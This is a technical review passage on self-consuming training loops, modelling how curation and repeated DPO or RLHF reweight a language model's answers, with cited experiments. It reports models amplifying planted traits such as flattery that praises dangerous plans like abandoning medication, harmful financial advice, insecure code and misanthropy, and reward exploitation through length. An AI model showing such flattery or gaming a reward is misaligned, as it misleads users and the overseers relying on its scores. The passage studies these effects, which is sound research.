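Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), analysed this loop mathematically. Their motivating case was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. Enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, where later models can learn from them. In the analysis, a user who sees $K$ independent candidates picks $x_k$ with probability

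$$P(x_k \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model extended from two answers to $K$. If the next model learns the distribution of the winners exactly, the probability of answer $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(X_1)} + \dots + e^{r(X_{K-1})}}\right]$$

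where $X_1, \dots, X_{K-1}$ are the competing candidates. $H(x)$ is $K$ times the probability that $x$ wins against them, so an answer gains probability when $H$ is above 1. $H$ is always below $K$, which means that a choice between two candidates can never quite double an answer's probability in one round.

With many candidates, the denominator settles close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$, and the rule becomes

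$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its reward, then divides by the average of that exponential so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of B by $e \approx 2.72$. The table compares this with a choice between two candidates. As before, $D$ is the chance that two answers to the prompt differ.

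| Rounds | Share of B, many candidates | $D$ | Share of B, two candidates | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.32 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.48 | 27% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.46 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.28 | 47% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.05 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 | 98% | 0.05 |

Diversity rises at first because the judge favours the less common answer. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds would report that selection had made the model more diverse, although both loops eventually converge on a single answer.

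After $t$ rounds of picking from many candidates, each answer's original probability has been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled. The optimal solution to the penalised objective in classic RLHF has the same form, with $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds of picking therefore match RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.1$, although no reward model has been fitted. Each further round acts like a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model.

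They also prove that, as the loop repeats, all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward, which keep the relative shares they had at the start. If two answers tie for the top reward and began at 6% and 2%, they end at 75% and 25%. If only one answer has the top reward, the model ends up giving only that answer.

The proof assumes that the reward stays the same in every round and that the starting model gives the highest-reward answers with positive probability. It also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, which excludes sampling noise and imperfect training. With finite samples, answers tied for the highest reward would not keep their shares. The judge scores them equally, so the random process from the previous section would continue among them until one replaced the others.

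Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that when some answers have rewards just below the highest, a tiny change in the rewards can make the loop converge to an entirely different set of answers. Such a change affects the end state more than a short run. If answers A and B start at 50% each and B's reward is higher by 0.01, B eventually takes over, but its share is only 52.5% after ten rounds.

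Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image model trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated choice kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class, the class proportions still became increasingly uneven over 20 rounds, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Selection can therefore shift a trait that the reward doesn't measure, as long as the trait is correlated with something that the reward does measure.

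### Adding real data

Suppose that a fixed share $\alpha$ of every round's training data comes from a reference distribution, such as human text or the starting model's own answers, and the rest consists of picked answers. The rule becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

In the example with many candidates, selection raises the share of B while the real reference data pulls it back towards 20%. The share settles at 44% if half of the data is real and at 88% if only a tenth is, so A never disappears.

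Ferbach and colleagues proved that retraining on a mix of real data and selected outputs gives a higher average $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, than the reference distribution and keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of it. The divergence bound holds only when $\alpha$, the fraction of real data, is greater than $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates to choose from. With four candidates, this requires more than 75% real data, and at exactly 80% the bound is 1.39 nats. In their confidence experiment, where two thirds of the data was real, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average confidence rose and then levelled off.

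Zhao and colleagues showed that when the share of real data is above the same threshold, the loop has exactly one stable distribution and approaches it from any starting point. With four candidates and 80% real data, the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fifth per round. Above the threshold, small changes in the reward also cause only small changes in the stable distribution. For very large pools, they found an explicit formula for the stable distribution, and any positive share of real data is enough for the loop to settle, provided the data include some of the highest-reward answers. They left open whether a loop with a small pool settles when the share is below the threshold.

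Accumulating generated answers doesn't give the same protection, because the original data make up an ever smaller share of the total. Suppose each round adds a batch of selected answers, equal in size to the original data, and the model is retrained on everything. In the example with many candidates, B's share reaches about 65% after ten rounds, compared with over 99.9% under the replace rule. B's share keeps growing after that, because round $k$ moves it by an amount proportional to $1/(k+1)$, and the sum of these steps has no limit as long as A survives. Accumulation therefore only slows the loss of diversity from selection, although it does limit the loss from sampling noise.

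### Judges who disagree

Real judges assign different rewards to the same answer, and whether their disagreement preserves diversity depends on how their votes are combined. Zhao and colleagues add random variation in taste separately for each candidate in the pool. With many candidates, the variation averages out, and the loop behaves as if there were one judge whose weight for an answer is the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all raters. The model still collapses, usually onto answers that divide people. For example, an answer that every rater scores 1 has a weight of 2.7. An answer that half the raters score 3 and the other half score −1 has the same average reward but a weight of 10.2, so the loop favors it.

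The outcome is different if each choice belongs to one rater who compares the whole pool. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let one reward function, $r_1$, decide with probability $q$ and another, $r_2$, decide the rest of the time. For large pools, the rule is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

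Each reward has its own denominator, which protects rare answers. If answers that score highly under $r_1$ become rare, the average of $e^{r_1}$ falls, and the few that remain get a larger boost whenever $r_1$ is used for selection. In Zhao and colleagues' model, all raters share one denominator, so rare answers don't get this larger boost.

For two answers the stable mixture has a simple form. Let $r_1$ favour A by $\Delta$ and $r_2$ favour B by the same amount. Setting the two answers' multipliers equal gives a stable share for A of

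$$a = \frac{q\,(e^{\Delta}+1) - 1}{e^{\Delta}-1}$$

If the formula gives a value above 1 or below 0, the model collapses onto A or B.

| How often $r_1$ decides | Stable share of A, $\Delta = 1$ | Stable share of A, $\Delta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 61% |
| 80% | 100% | 83% |

When both sides have strong preferences, each answer's final share is close to how often the side that favours it decides. When their preferences are mild, the majority's favourite gets a larger share than that or eliminates the other answer. Falahati and colleagues prove a general version for groups of near-optimal answers, with upper and lower bounds on each group's final share. These bounds approach $q$ as the preferences move further apart.

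Their proof also assumes that every answer outside the two groups loses probability in every round, which rules out a good compromise. Suppose that $\Delta = 3$, that each side rates its own favourite 3 and the other's 0, and that the two sides decide equally often. A third answer that both rate 2.4 would then grow from any small share until it replaced both favourites. The same thing happened in their simulation with points on a plane. When the two preferred locations were less than about 2 units apart, the model collapsed onto the region between them. Disagreement therefore preserves diversity only if no available answer satisfies both sides well enough. Even then, it preserves only the variety between the two groups, and each group can still narrow towards its own best answer.

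Falahati and colleagues rewarded different image classes on CIFAR-10 and measured the entropy of the classes that the model generated. This entropy was equivalent to 1.0 equally common classes with a single preference, 3.0 with two equally weighted preferences, and 5.4 with five. Two preferences weighted 30% and 70% also ended at 1.0, so the 30% preference did not prevent collapse to a single class. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on two preferred text lengths and found that the lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart. Text length is easy to control, so this result is weak evidence about opinions or style.

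The same paper describes the stable mixture as a *Nash bargaining solution*, the outcome that maximises the product of each party's gain over what it would get without a deal. For mixtures of two favourites, each party's gain is proportional to its favourite's share. With weights $q$ and $1-q$, the product is a constant times $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $a = q$. This interpretation does not show that $q$ is a fair weight, since whoever runs the loop can set it.

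Diversity does not survive when two parties filter a model's answers one after the other. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner first selects what the model learns from, and the public then selects which of its outputs circulate and return as data. In their analysis, the outcome depends on how far the two sides' favourite answers overlap. If the favourites are identical, the model collapses onto them. If they overlap partly, only the shared favourites survive. If they have nothing in common, the owner's favourites set the range and the public chooses within it.

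A short calculation supports the first two results and casts some doubt on the third. If each round trained only on answers that had passed both filters, and the pools were large, the two multipliers would combine into $e^{r_O(x) + r_P(x)}$, where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the rewards of the owner and the public. The answers with the highest total reward would then dominate, and the order of the filters would make no difference. Shared favourites have the highest total whenever they exist. Where there are none, strong public preferences could outweigh the owner's. The owner's advantage must therefore come from how the public's choices re-enter the data, and filtering first does not guarantee it.

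The language experiment in *The Alignment Game* does not settle this, because the paper is inconsistent about what the owner preferred. GPT-2 generated short texts, and each side preferred a certain number of words. When the two preferences did not overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and the result falls within that range only if the second is right. The paper also proves that no loop using its two-stage selection can simultaneously keep what each side alone prefers, treat both sides equally and be independent of the starting model.

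All these loops contain a single model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that also train on each other's outputs. With enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. A larger share of human-picked answers raises an isolated model's average reward in the long run. In a pair, it can lower the average reward even for the model whose share was increased, because the change alters the other model's outputs, which the first model then trains on.

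### The selection differential

These results describe the whole distribution, which nobody can observe for a real language model. A trait score is easier to measure, and it obeys a similar rule. Take a pool of $n$ answers with trait scores $z_i$. Let $w_i$ be the number of copies of answer $i$ in the training data divided by the average number per answer. If the judge keeps two of six answers, $w_i$ is 3 for each of those two and 0 for the other four, and its mean is 1. The selection differential, $S$, is the mean score of the kept answers minus the mean of the pool:

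$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,z_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

The last step holds because the mean of $w$ is 1. The selection differential is therefore the covariance between being kept and having the trait. It is the first term of the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population:

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

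The second term covers changes that occur as the trait is passed on. In a training loop, it is the difference between the average score of the kept answers and the average score of the model's answers after it has trained on them. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that the equation only divides a change into parts, without any assumption about its causes. It always holds, but using it to forecast a change requires an assumption about each term.

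It also explains the speed of the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied. With many candidates, $w$ is $e^r$ divided by its average. If the "trait" is $e^r$ itself and training is exact, the covariance becomes

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[e^r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}[e^r]}$$

The gain in each round is proportional to the variance that remains, so the loop slows down as the answers become equally good.

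To forecast $S$ for other traits, suppose that the judge gives each answer a score, and that the average trait value rises in a straight line with that score. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's score and the trait, and $\sigma_z$ the standard deviation of the trait within the pool. An answer whose judge score is one standard deviation above average then has a trait value that is $\rho\,\sigma_z$ above average, so

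$$S \approx i\,\rho\,\sigma_z$$

where $i$ is the average judge score of the kept answers, in standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, the best of six lies 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on average and the second best 0.64. Keeping both gives $i \approx 0.95$. The selection differential is then almost equal to the spread times the correlation. With a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the kept answers score about 4.8 points above the pool. Choosing more strictly has a limited effect, since even keeping only the best of 100 answers raises $i$ to just 2.5.

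The approximation is inaccurate near the end of a scale. Suppose each answer either chooses a gamble (1) or doesn't (0), and the judge always prefers the gamble. If three of six answers choose the gamble, the mean and spread are both 0.5. Both kept answers choose the gamble, so $S$ is 0.5, close to the formula's 0.48. If five of six choose it, the spread is 0.37 and the formula gives 0.36, but $S$ can't exceed 0.17 because the mean is already 0.83 and the maximum is 1.

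The formula shows why no judge can move a uniform pool. If all six answers have a trait score of 50, any two of them average 50, and the selection differential is zero whatever the judge prefers. The spread has to exist within each pool, because the judge compares only answers to the same prompt. A model that always scores 0 on half of the prompts and always 100 on the other half has a standard deviation of 50 across all its answers, but selection can't change its average. The answers may also differ widely in wording while being identical in the trait. (Adding answers from another model can restore the spread, as a later section explains.)

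Even a very small correlation between a judge's scores and a trait can matter more than sampling noise. Suppose each round keeps two answers for each of 100 prompts. The sampling error in the mean of these 200 answers is about 0.07 standard deviations. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.07 with the trait moves the mean by about the same amount in one round. Over ten rounds, the shifts from selection add up while the random shifts partly cancel, so a correlation of 0.02 is enough to match the noise if the spread stays constant.

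### From the kept answers to the next model

The selection differential describes the data. How far the model follows depends on training, and the *breeder's equation* describes this with one number:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the response, the change in the model's average trait score from one round to the next. In animal breeding, $h^2$ is the heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. In a training loop, $h^2$ is how far the model moves from the pool's mean toward the kept answers' mean, as a fraction of the distance between them. The equation follows from the Price equation if the second term always cancels the same fraction, $1 - h^2$, of the first. If supervised training reproduced the kept answers exactly, $h^2$ would be 1.

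The equation leaves out changes that occur without selection. Liu's models used more connecting words and fewer question marks after training on their own texts, even though no judge had selected the texts. If training itself favors or disfavors a trait in this way, the trait's average changes even when $S$ is zero, and the forecast needs a separate term for this bias.

Selection also reduces the spread it depends on. If a judge ranks normally distributed answers purely by the trait and keeps two of six, the kept answers have about two thirds of the original standard deviation. If the next model reproduces this narrower spread, each selection differential is a third smaller than the one before. The total shift then approaches 2.9 times the original standard deviation, and 80% of it occurs in the first four rounds. A judge whose ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait moves the mean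 half as far in the first round but reduces the standard deviation by only 7%. This calculation assumes that the judge measures the trait without error. A later section covers selection on noisy scores.

### A test with two traits

A five-week project, which its author described on an online forum in July 2026, tested these equations on language models. The author first fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have one of two traits. One was a taste for risk, measured as the share of answers that chose the riskier gamble. The other was a tendency to write insecure code. To measure this, the author used the original model, before any fine-tuning, to rate answers to three questions about coding habits from 0 to 1 by how insecure they were. These ratings measured how the model being tested described its code, not the code itself.

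In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred most. The author then trained the model on the kept answers with the supervised loss and measured the trait again on separate prompts. The author varied the judge, the source of the candidates and the source of the alternatives, and recorded two quantities for every round: the standard deviation of the trait within each pool (the spread) and the trait's correlation with the judge's preferences (the agreement).

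The simplest forecast, which has no adjustable parameters, was that the model's next score would equal the average score of the kept answers. This is the breeder's equation with $h^2 = 1$. Over 340 rounds, it missed by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little more than a third less than the 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

The project also checked whether multiplying spread by agreement gives the selection differential. Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differentials ($R^2 = 0.80$). Much of this fit was expected, because the differential is always a covariance by the Price equation, and the project calculated agreement from the same judge's scores that decided which answers to keep. The result mainly shows that the straight-line approximation works reasonably well for real judges and for scores that are far from normally distributed.

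Forecasting a whole run is a harder test of the rule. The author measured the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round, held them fixed, and applied the rule repeatedly. The forecasts missed the final trait scores by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the movement came in the first few rounds, and the runs then levelled off, as one would expect if selection was using up the spread.

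To reproduce the differences between runs, the author added random errors to the measurement of the trait, the judge's picks and the result of training. The simulated runs changed direction 1.22 times on average and the real ones 1.20 times. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.387 in the simulated runs and 0.370 in the real runs. The bands meant to contain 80% of the real final scores contained 89%, so they were somewhat too wide. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author based the size of the random errors on those observed in the real runs.

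The forecasts failed mainly when the judge's correlation with the trait changed during a run. This correlation depends on the answers the judge compares, so it can change even if the judge does not. (A later section covers judges whose preferences change.) In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, such changes sent some scores up and others down. In a single further run, a rule that always preferred the least risky answer replaced the judge, and a score that had climbed almost to the top of the scale fell.

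These are the most direct measurements of a selection differential in a language-model loop so far, but they come from one short project with two small models, two traits and only a few rounds per run. They also cover only supervised training on kept answers. For preference training, Sun, Conmy and Engels forecast in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* how DPO would change the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expresses. They used only the model's internal activations on the preference pairs, without running the training, and their forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. The study used a single pass of training on a fixed dataset, which leaves open whether such forecasts would hold when the model writes the next round's pairs itself.

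## What repeated preference optimisation does to the distribution

Preference training, like the selection loops in the previous section, reweights the answers that a model can already give. It also uses rejected answers and penalises departure from a reference model. The result of many rounds is easy to calculate for an idealised loop, but in a real one it depends heavily on which answers the judge compares and how far training proceeds in each round.

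### The ideal solution over many rounds

Classic RLHF and DPO have the same target. For a single prompt, both look for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

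Solving this definition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. If we substitute this into $J$, the reference model cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

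Now suppose that the reward of each answer stays the same and that every round reaches its optimum. If the developer refreshes the reference, so that each round starts from the latest model and penalises departure from it, each round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $T$ rounds the model is

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the solution of a single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.01$. If the reference stays fixed at the original model, every round has the same optimum, so rounds after the first change nothing.

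The table tracks three answers, A, B and C, with a refreshed reference. Their initial probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values of $r/\beta$ are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Entropy and KL divergence are in nats.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Entropy | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 33.5% | 30.0% | 36.5% | 1.10 | 0.09 |
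| 5 | 13.3% | 21.7% | 64.9% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 91.6% | 0.33 | 1.24 |

With a fixed reference, the model would stay at the second row for good.

As in the earlier example of selection, diversity rises at first because the best answer started as the rarest. In general, entropy rises as long as reward and log-probability covary negatively under the current model, meaning the judge tends to prefer less common answers. If the rewards of A and C were swapped, entropy would fall to 0.94 in the first round. Answer B becomes slightly more likely in the first round, when it is better than the average answer, and then less likely as the average improves.

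The penalty also gives little protection over many rounds if the reference model changes between rounds. In the example, each round moves the model at most 0.023 nats from the previous round's model. After ten rounds, the model is 1.24 nats from the starting model, more than five times the sum of the ten steps. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when the steps are small and in the same direction, so limiting each step only loosely limits the total.

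### When an answer's reward depends on its rivals

The calculation assumes that each answer has a fixed reward. DPO can recover such rewards from comparisons if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and with enough data it then makes no difference which pairs the judge sees. Real judges may not follow the model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed what happens when they don't, mainly for *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO with an explicit solution for any pattern of preferences:

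$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

Here $w_t(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from the pool in round $t$. The paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity in this formula. The win rate replaces the reward, and it changes when the model's answers change, even if the judge's preferences stay the same.

This change can speed up the loss of diversity, because training separates the good answers more sharply as the model stops writing bad ones. Suppose that the judge gives answers A, B and C rewards of 5, 4 and 0. When 90% of the pool is C and the rest is split evenly between A and B, A wins 96% of its comparisons and B wins 92%. At $\beta = 0.1$, one round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.4. Once C has shrunk to 10% of the pool, A and B are mostly compared with each other. Their win rates fall to 65% and 44%, and one round multiplies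 the odds by 8. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a small group of good answers has clearly higher rewards than a long tail of bad ones and the good answers differ enough in reward.

Their model of the loop has two settings besides $\beta$. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of compared answers that come from the current model, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, $\gamma$, sets how much the reference follows the current model. The reference is proportional to $\pi_t^{\gamma}\,\pi_0^{1-\gamma}$, so it stays fixed at the original model when $\gamma = 0$ and is fully refreshed each round when $\gamma = 1$. With fixed rewards, the loop approaches $\pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is the distribution that ten fully refreshed rounds would produce, which puts C at 92% in the earlier example. Keeping a small weight on the original model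 therefore stops the drift eventually, but only after the model has moved far from the original.

The long-run result depends on the pattern of preferences. Suppose the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking, in which an answer beats those far below it at least as reliably as those just below it. With a fully refreshed reference, only one answer eventually survives. Entropy can rise at first, as in the three-answer example, but from some point on it falls in every round. With a partly refreshed reference, the top answer's share approaches 100% as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\gamma))$ grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because the original model's probabilities always remain as a factor in the final distribution and so matter as long as $\beta(1-\gamma)$ isn't small.

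Preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and that all compared answers come from the current model. With a fully refreshed reference, a model that starts near an even mixture, but not exactly at it, never settles at any value of $\beta$ and keeps moving from one favourite answer to the next. With a fixed reference, the theorems guarantee that it settles if $\beta$ is above 0.26 and oscillates if $\beta$ is below 0.17. If the model doesn't settle, the sign of the measured drift could depend on the round in which the experimenter stops.

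To see how common these patterns are, Chen and colleagues built preference tables for groups of four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and ran 3,000 simulated rounds on each. After filtering, 4,924 tables had a consistent ranking and 118 had a cycle. A stronger refresh or a smaller $\beta$ pushed entropy towards zero in the tables with a consistent ranking and increased the oscillation in those with a cycle. The number of cycles is weak evidence about real judges, because the simulation picked a quality such as helpfulness or correctness at random for each comparison, which can create cycles by itself. No language model was trained, so the simulations check the mathematics but don't test whether it fits real networks. The paper reports the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

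### Early experiments with repeated DPO

Earlier experiments with language models had found losses of diversity. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first round was supervised training on reference solutions. In each later round of the DPO version, the model wrote new answers and was trained to prefer a correct one to an incorrect one. Each round started from the model produced by the previous round.

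Wu and colleagues found that repeated DPO raised accuracy but reduced diversity, a combination they call *self-improvement reversal*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 71.0%. To measure diversity, they drew 50 answers to each problem and calculated distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations. All three fell over the rounds, among correct and incorrect answers alike, so removing mistakes does not fully explain the loss. Repeated supervised training on correct answers also reduced diversity, slightly more than DPO did by the embedding measure.

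They then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so most of the gain came from making correct answers more frequent. This agrees with the ideal solution, which multiplies existing probabilities and cannot introduce an answer that the model never gives. Repeated DPO on GSM8K also improved accuracy on a separate algebra test, but it widened the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

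Another early finding was that responses grew longer. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first compared sources of preference pairs in a single round of training with a Mistral model. Training on existing answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, gave responses averaging 1,664 characters. Replacing those answers with the model's own, ranked by a reward model called PairRM, raised the average to 2,198. Ranking with PairRM alone did not cause the increase, because using it to rank the UltraFeedback answers gave an average of 1,623. More rounds made responses longer still, a problem known as *length exploitation*, but also improved benchmark scores.

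Shen and colleagues suspected that the cause was the similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. The two answers had an average embedding similarity of 0.86 when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 in UltraFeedback. A reward model has trouble ranking such similar texts, but DPO still pushes their probabilities apart and may amplify a minor feature such as length. The comparison doesn't prove this, since a model's own answers differ from UltraFeedback's in other ways.

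Their remedy gives more weight to pairs in which the reference model already favours the chosen answer. It shortened the responses at a given level of performance, but it may cost diversity. If $c$ is the size of the correction, the ideal solution becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+c}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The power $1+c$ makes common answers more common even when the judge has no preference. With $c = 0.1$ and equal rewards, an answer that starts at 50%, with alternatives at 30% and 20%, would reach 74% after ten refreshed rounds. This calculation omits the supervised loss on chosen answers that Shen and colleagues added to stabilise training. The result suggests that a correction for drift in one trait needs a separate check for its effect on diversity.

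### When the newest model always wins

Roe and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of whether a trait gets stronger when a model repeatedly trains on its own output. They gave each model one of seven traits: a mystical tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, harmful financial advice ("misalignment"), and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They measured the last as general cautiousness because such a narrow opinion seemed unlikely to last through many rounds of training.

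The experiments used three training methods. Supervised training on answers to users' questions covered all seven traits. Supervised training on free-form documents, which imitates a future model learning from web text, covered three. DPO covered four (lucky, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy) and used only Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first round of DPO had 100 preference pairs, and later rounds had between 40 and 160.

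The traits grew reliably under continued DPO, but by different amounts. Bliss and lucky grew strongly, in some runs until they reached an extreme, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Lucky grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. It also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model.

The ideal solution helps to explain this growth. The chosen answers come from the latest model, $\pi_t$, and the rejected ones from the original, $\pi_0$. If answers $a$ and $b$ form a pair, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

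$$\frac{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_0(b)}{\pi_t(b)\,\pi_0(a)}$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $r(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. The design therefore rewards every difference between the new model and the old one. It doesn't matter whether a user would like the difference or whether it arose by chance. Let $d_t(y)$ be this log-ratio in round $t$. Putting the reward into the ideal solution gives, up to a constant that rescaling removes,

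$$d_{t+1} = \Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)d_t \ \text{ (continued)}, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,d_t \ \text{ (reinitialised)}$$

Here the log-odds of two answers change by a larger amount each round, whereas with a fixed reward they change by the same amount. Suppose an answer with the trait had a probability of 20% in the original model and 25% after the first round. At $\beta = 0.4$, the largest value in the experiments, two continued rounds would raise that probability to 41% and then 89%.

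By the same formula, reinitialised runs should also amplify the trait for any $\beta$ below 1. In the example, the probability would rise from 25% to 34%, then 60%, then 96%. But in the experiments, traits mostly did not grow in these runs, probably because training stopped far short of the optimum. Each round made a single pass over a few dozen to a few hundred pairs, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and used a low learning rate. These short steps add up in continued runs but not in reinitialised runs, where each round goes back to the starting model.

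Reinitialising may work because each round is short, in which case longer rounds might remove the protection. The results only partly support this explanation. The trait grew in one reinitialised set-up, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, but it stopped growing after the second round. When Roe and colleagues raised the learning rate much further, most models became incoherent without gaining much of the trait.

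The branching factor, a per-token measure of diversity, rose with the trait in the lucky runs, then collapsed in three of them after the second or third round. Those three had the weakest penalties and the most data: 120 pairs with $\beta = 0.025$, and 160 pairs with $\beta = 0.025$ or 0.05. Diversity also rises and then falls in the three-answer example, and these settings should move a model furthest through that sequence. But the three runs also lost coherence when the branching factor collapsed, and the example cannot represent coherence, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

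Most of the other DPO runs kept high coherence scores, but their sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. One bliss model wrote almost entirely in fragments of a few words each. A model's style can therefore change a lot while its coherence score stays high.

Traits usually faded or held steady in the supervised loops, but the results were sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew in a run that started from 24 examples and trained on 30 or 40 new answers per round, but with 26 starting examples it almost vanished by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in other runs it lasted for 20 rounds. This pattern is consistent with random drift causing much of the movement, because random steps shrink as the sample grows. Repeats with new random seeds often failed to reproduce the growth.

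Hopelessness grew in most of the repeats that started from the same trait-bearing model, which suggests that something in that model or its settings contributed alongside sampling noise. Trait growth also tended to ruin the text. One lucky model reached nearly the maximum score with answers that were mostly emojis, and hopeless models repeated the same apology over and over. The flattering models remained fluent but praised dangerous plans, such as giving up medication.

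The document experiments covered four models and many combinations of data sizes. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. For Qwen3-32B, misalignment and bliss grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

These supervised loops also help separate two possible causes of the growth under DPO, the starting weights and the reference model, because they have no reference model. Continuing from the previous model's weights made little difference to hopelessness, and a continued version of the document loop showed no clear growth. Carrying the weights forward is therefore not enough to amplify a trait. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers probably drives the growth, and continuing from the previous weights lets it accumulate.

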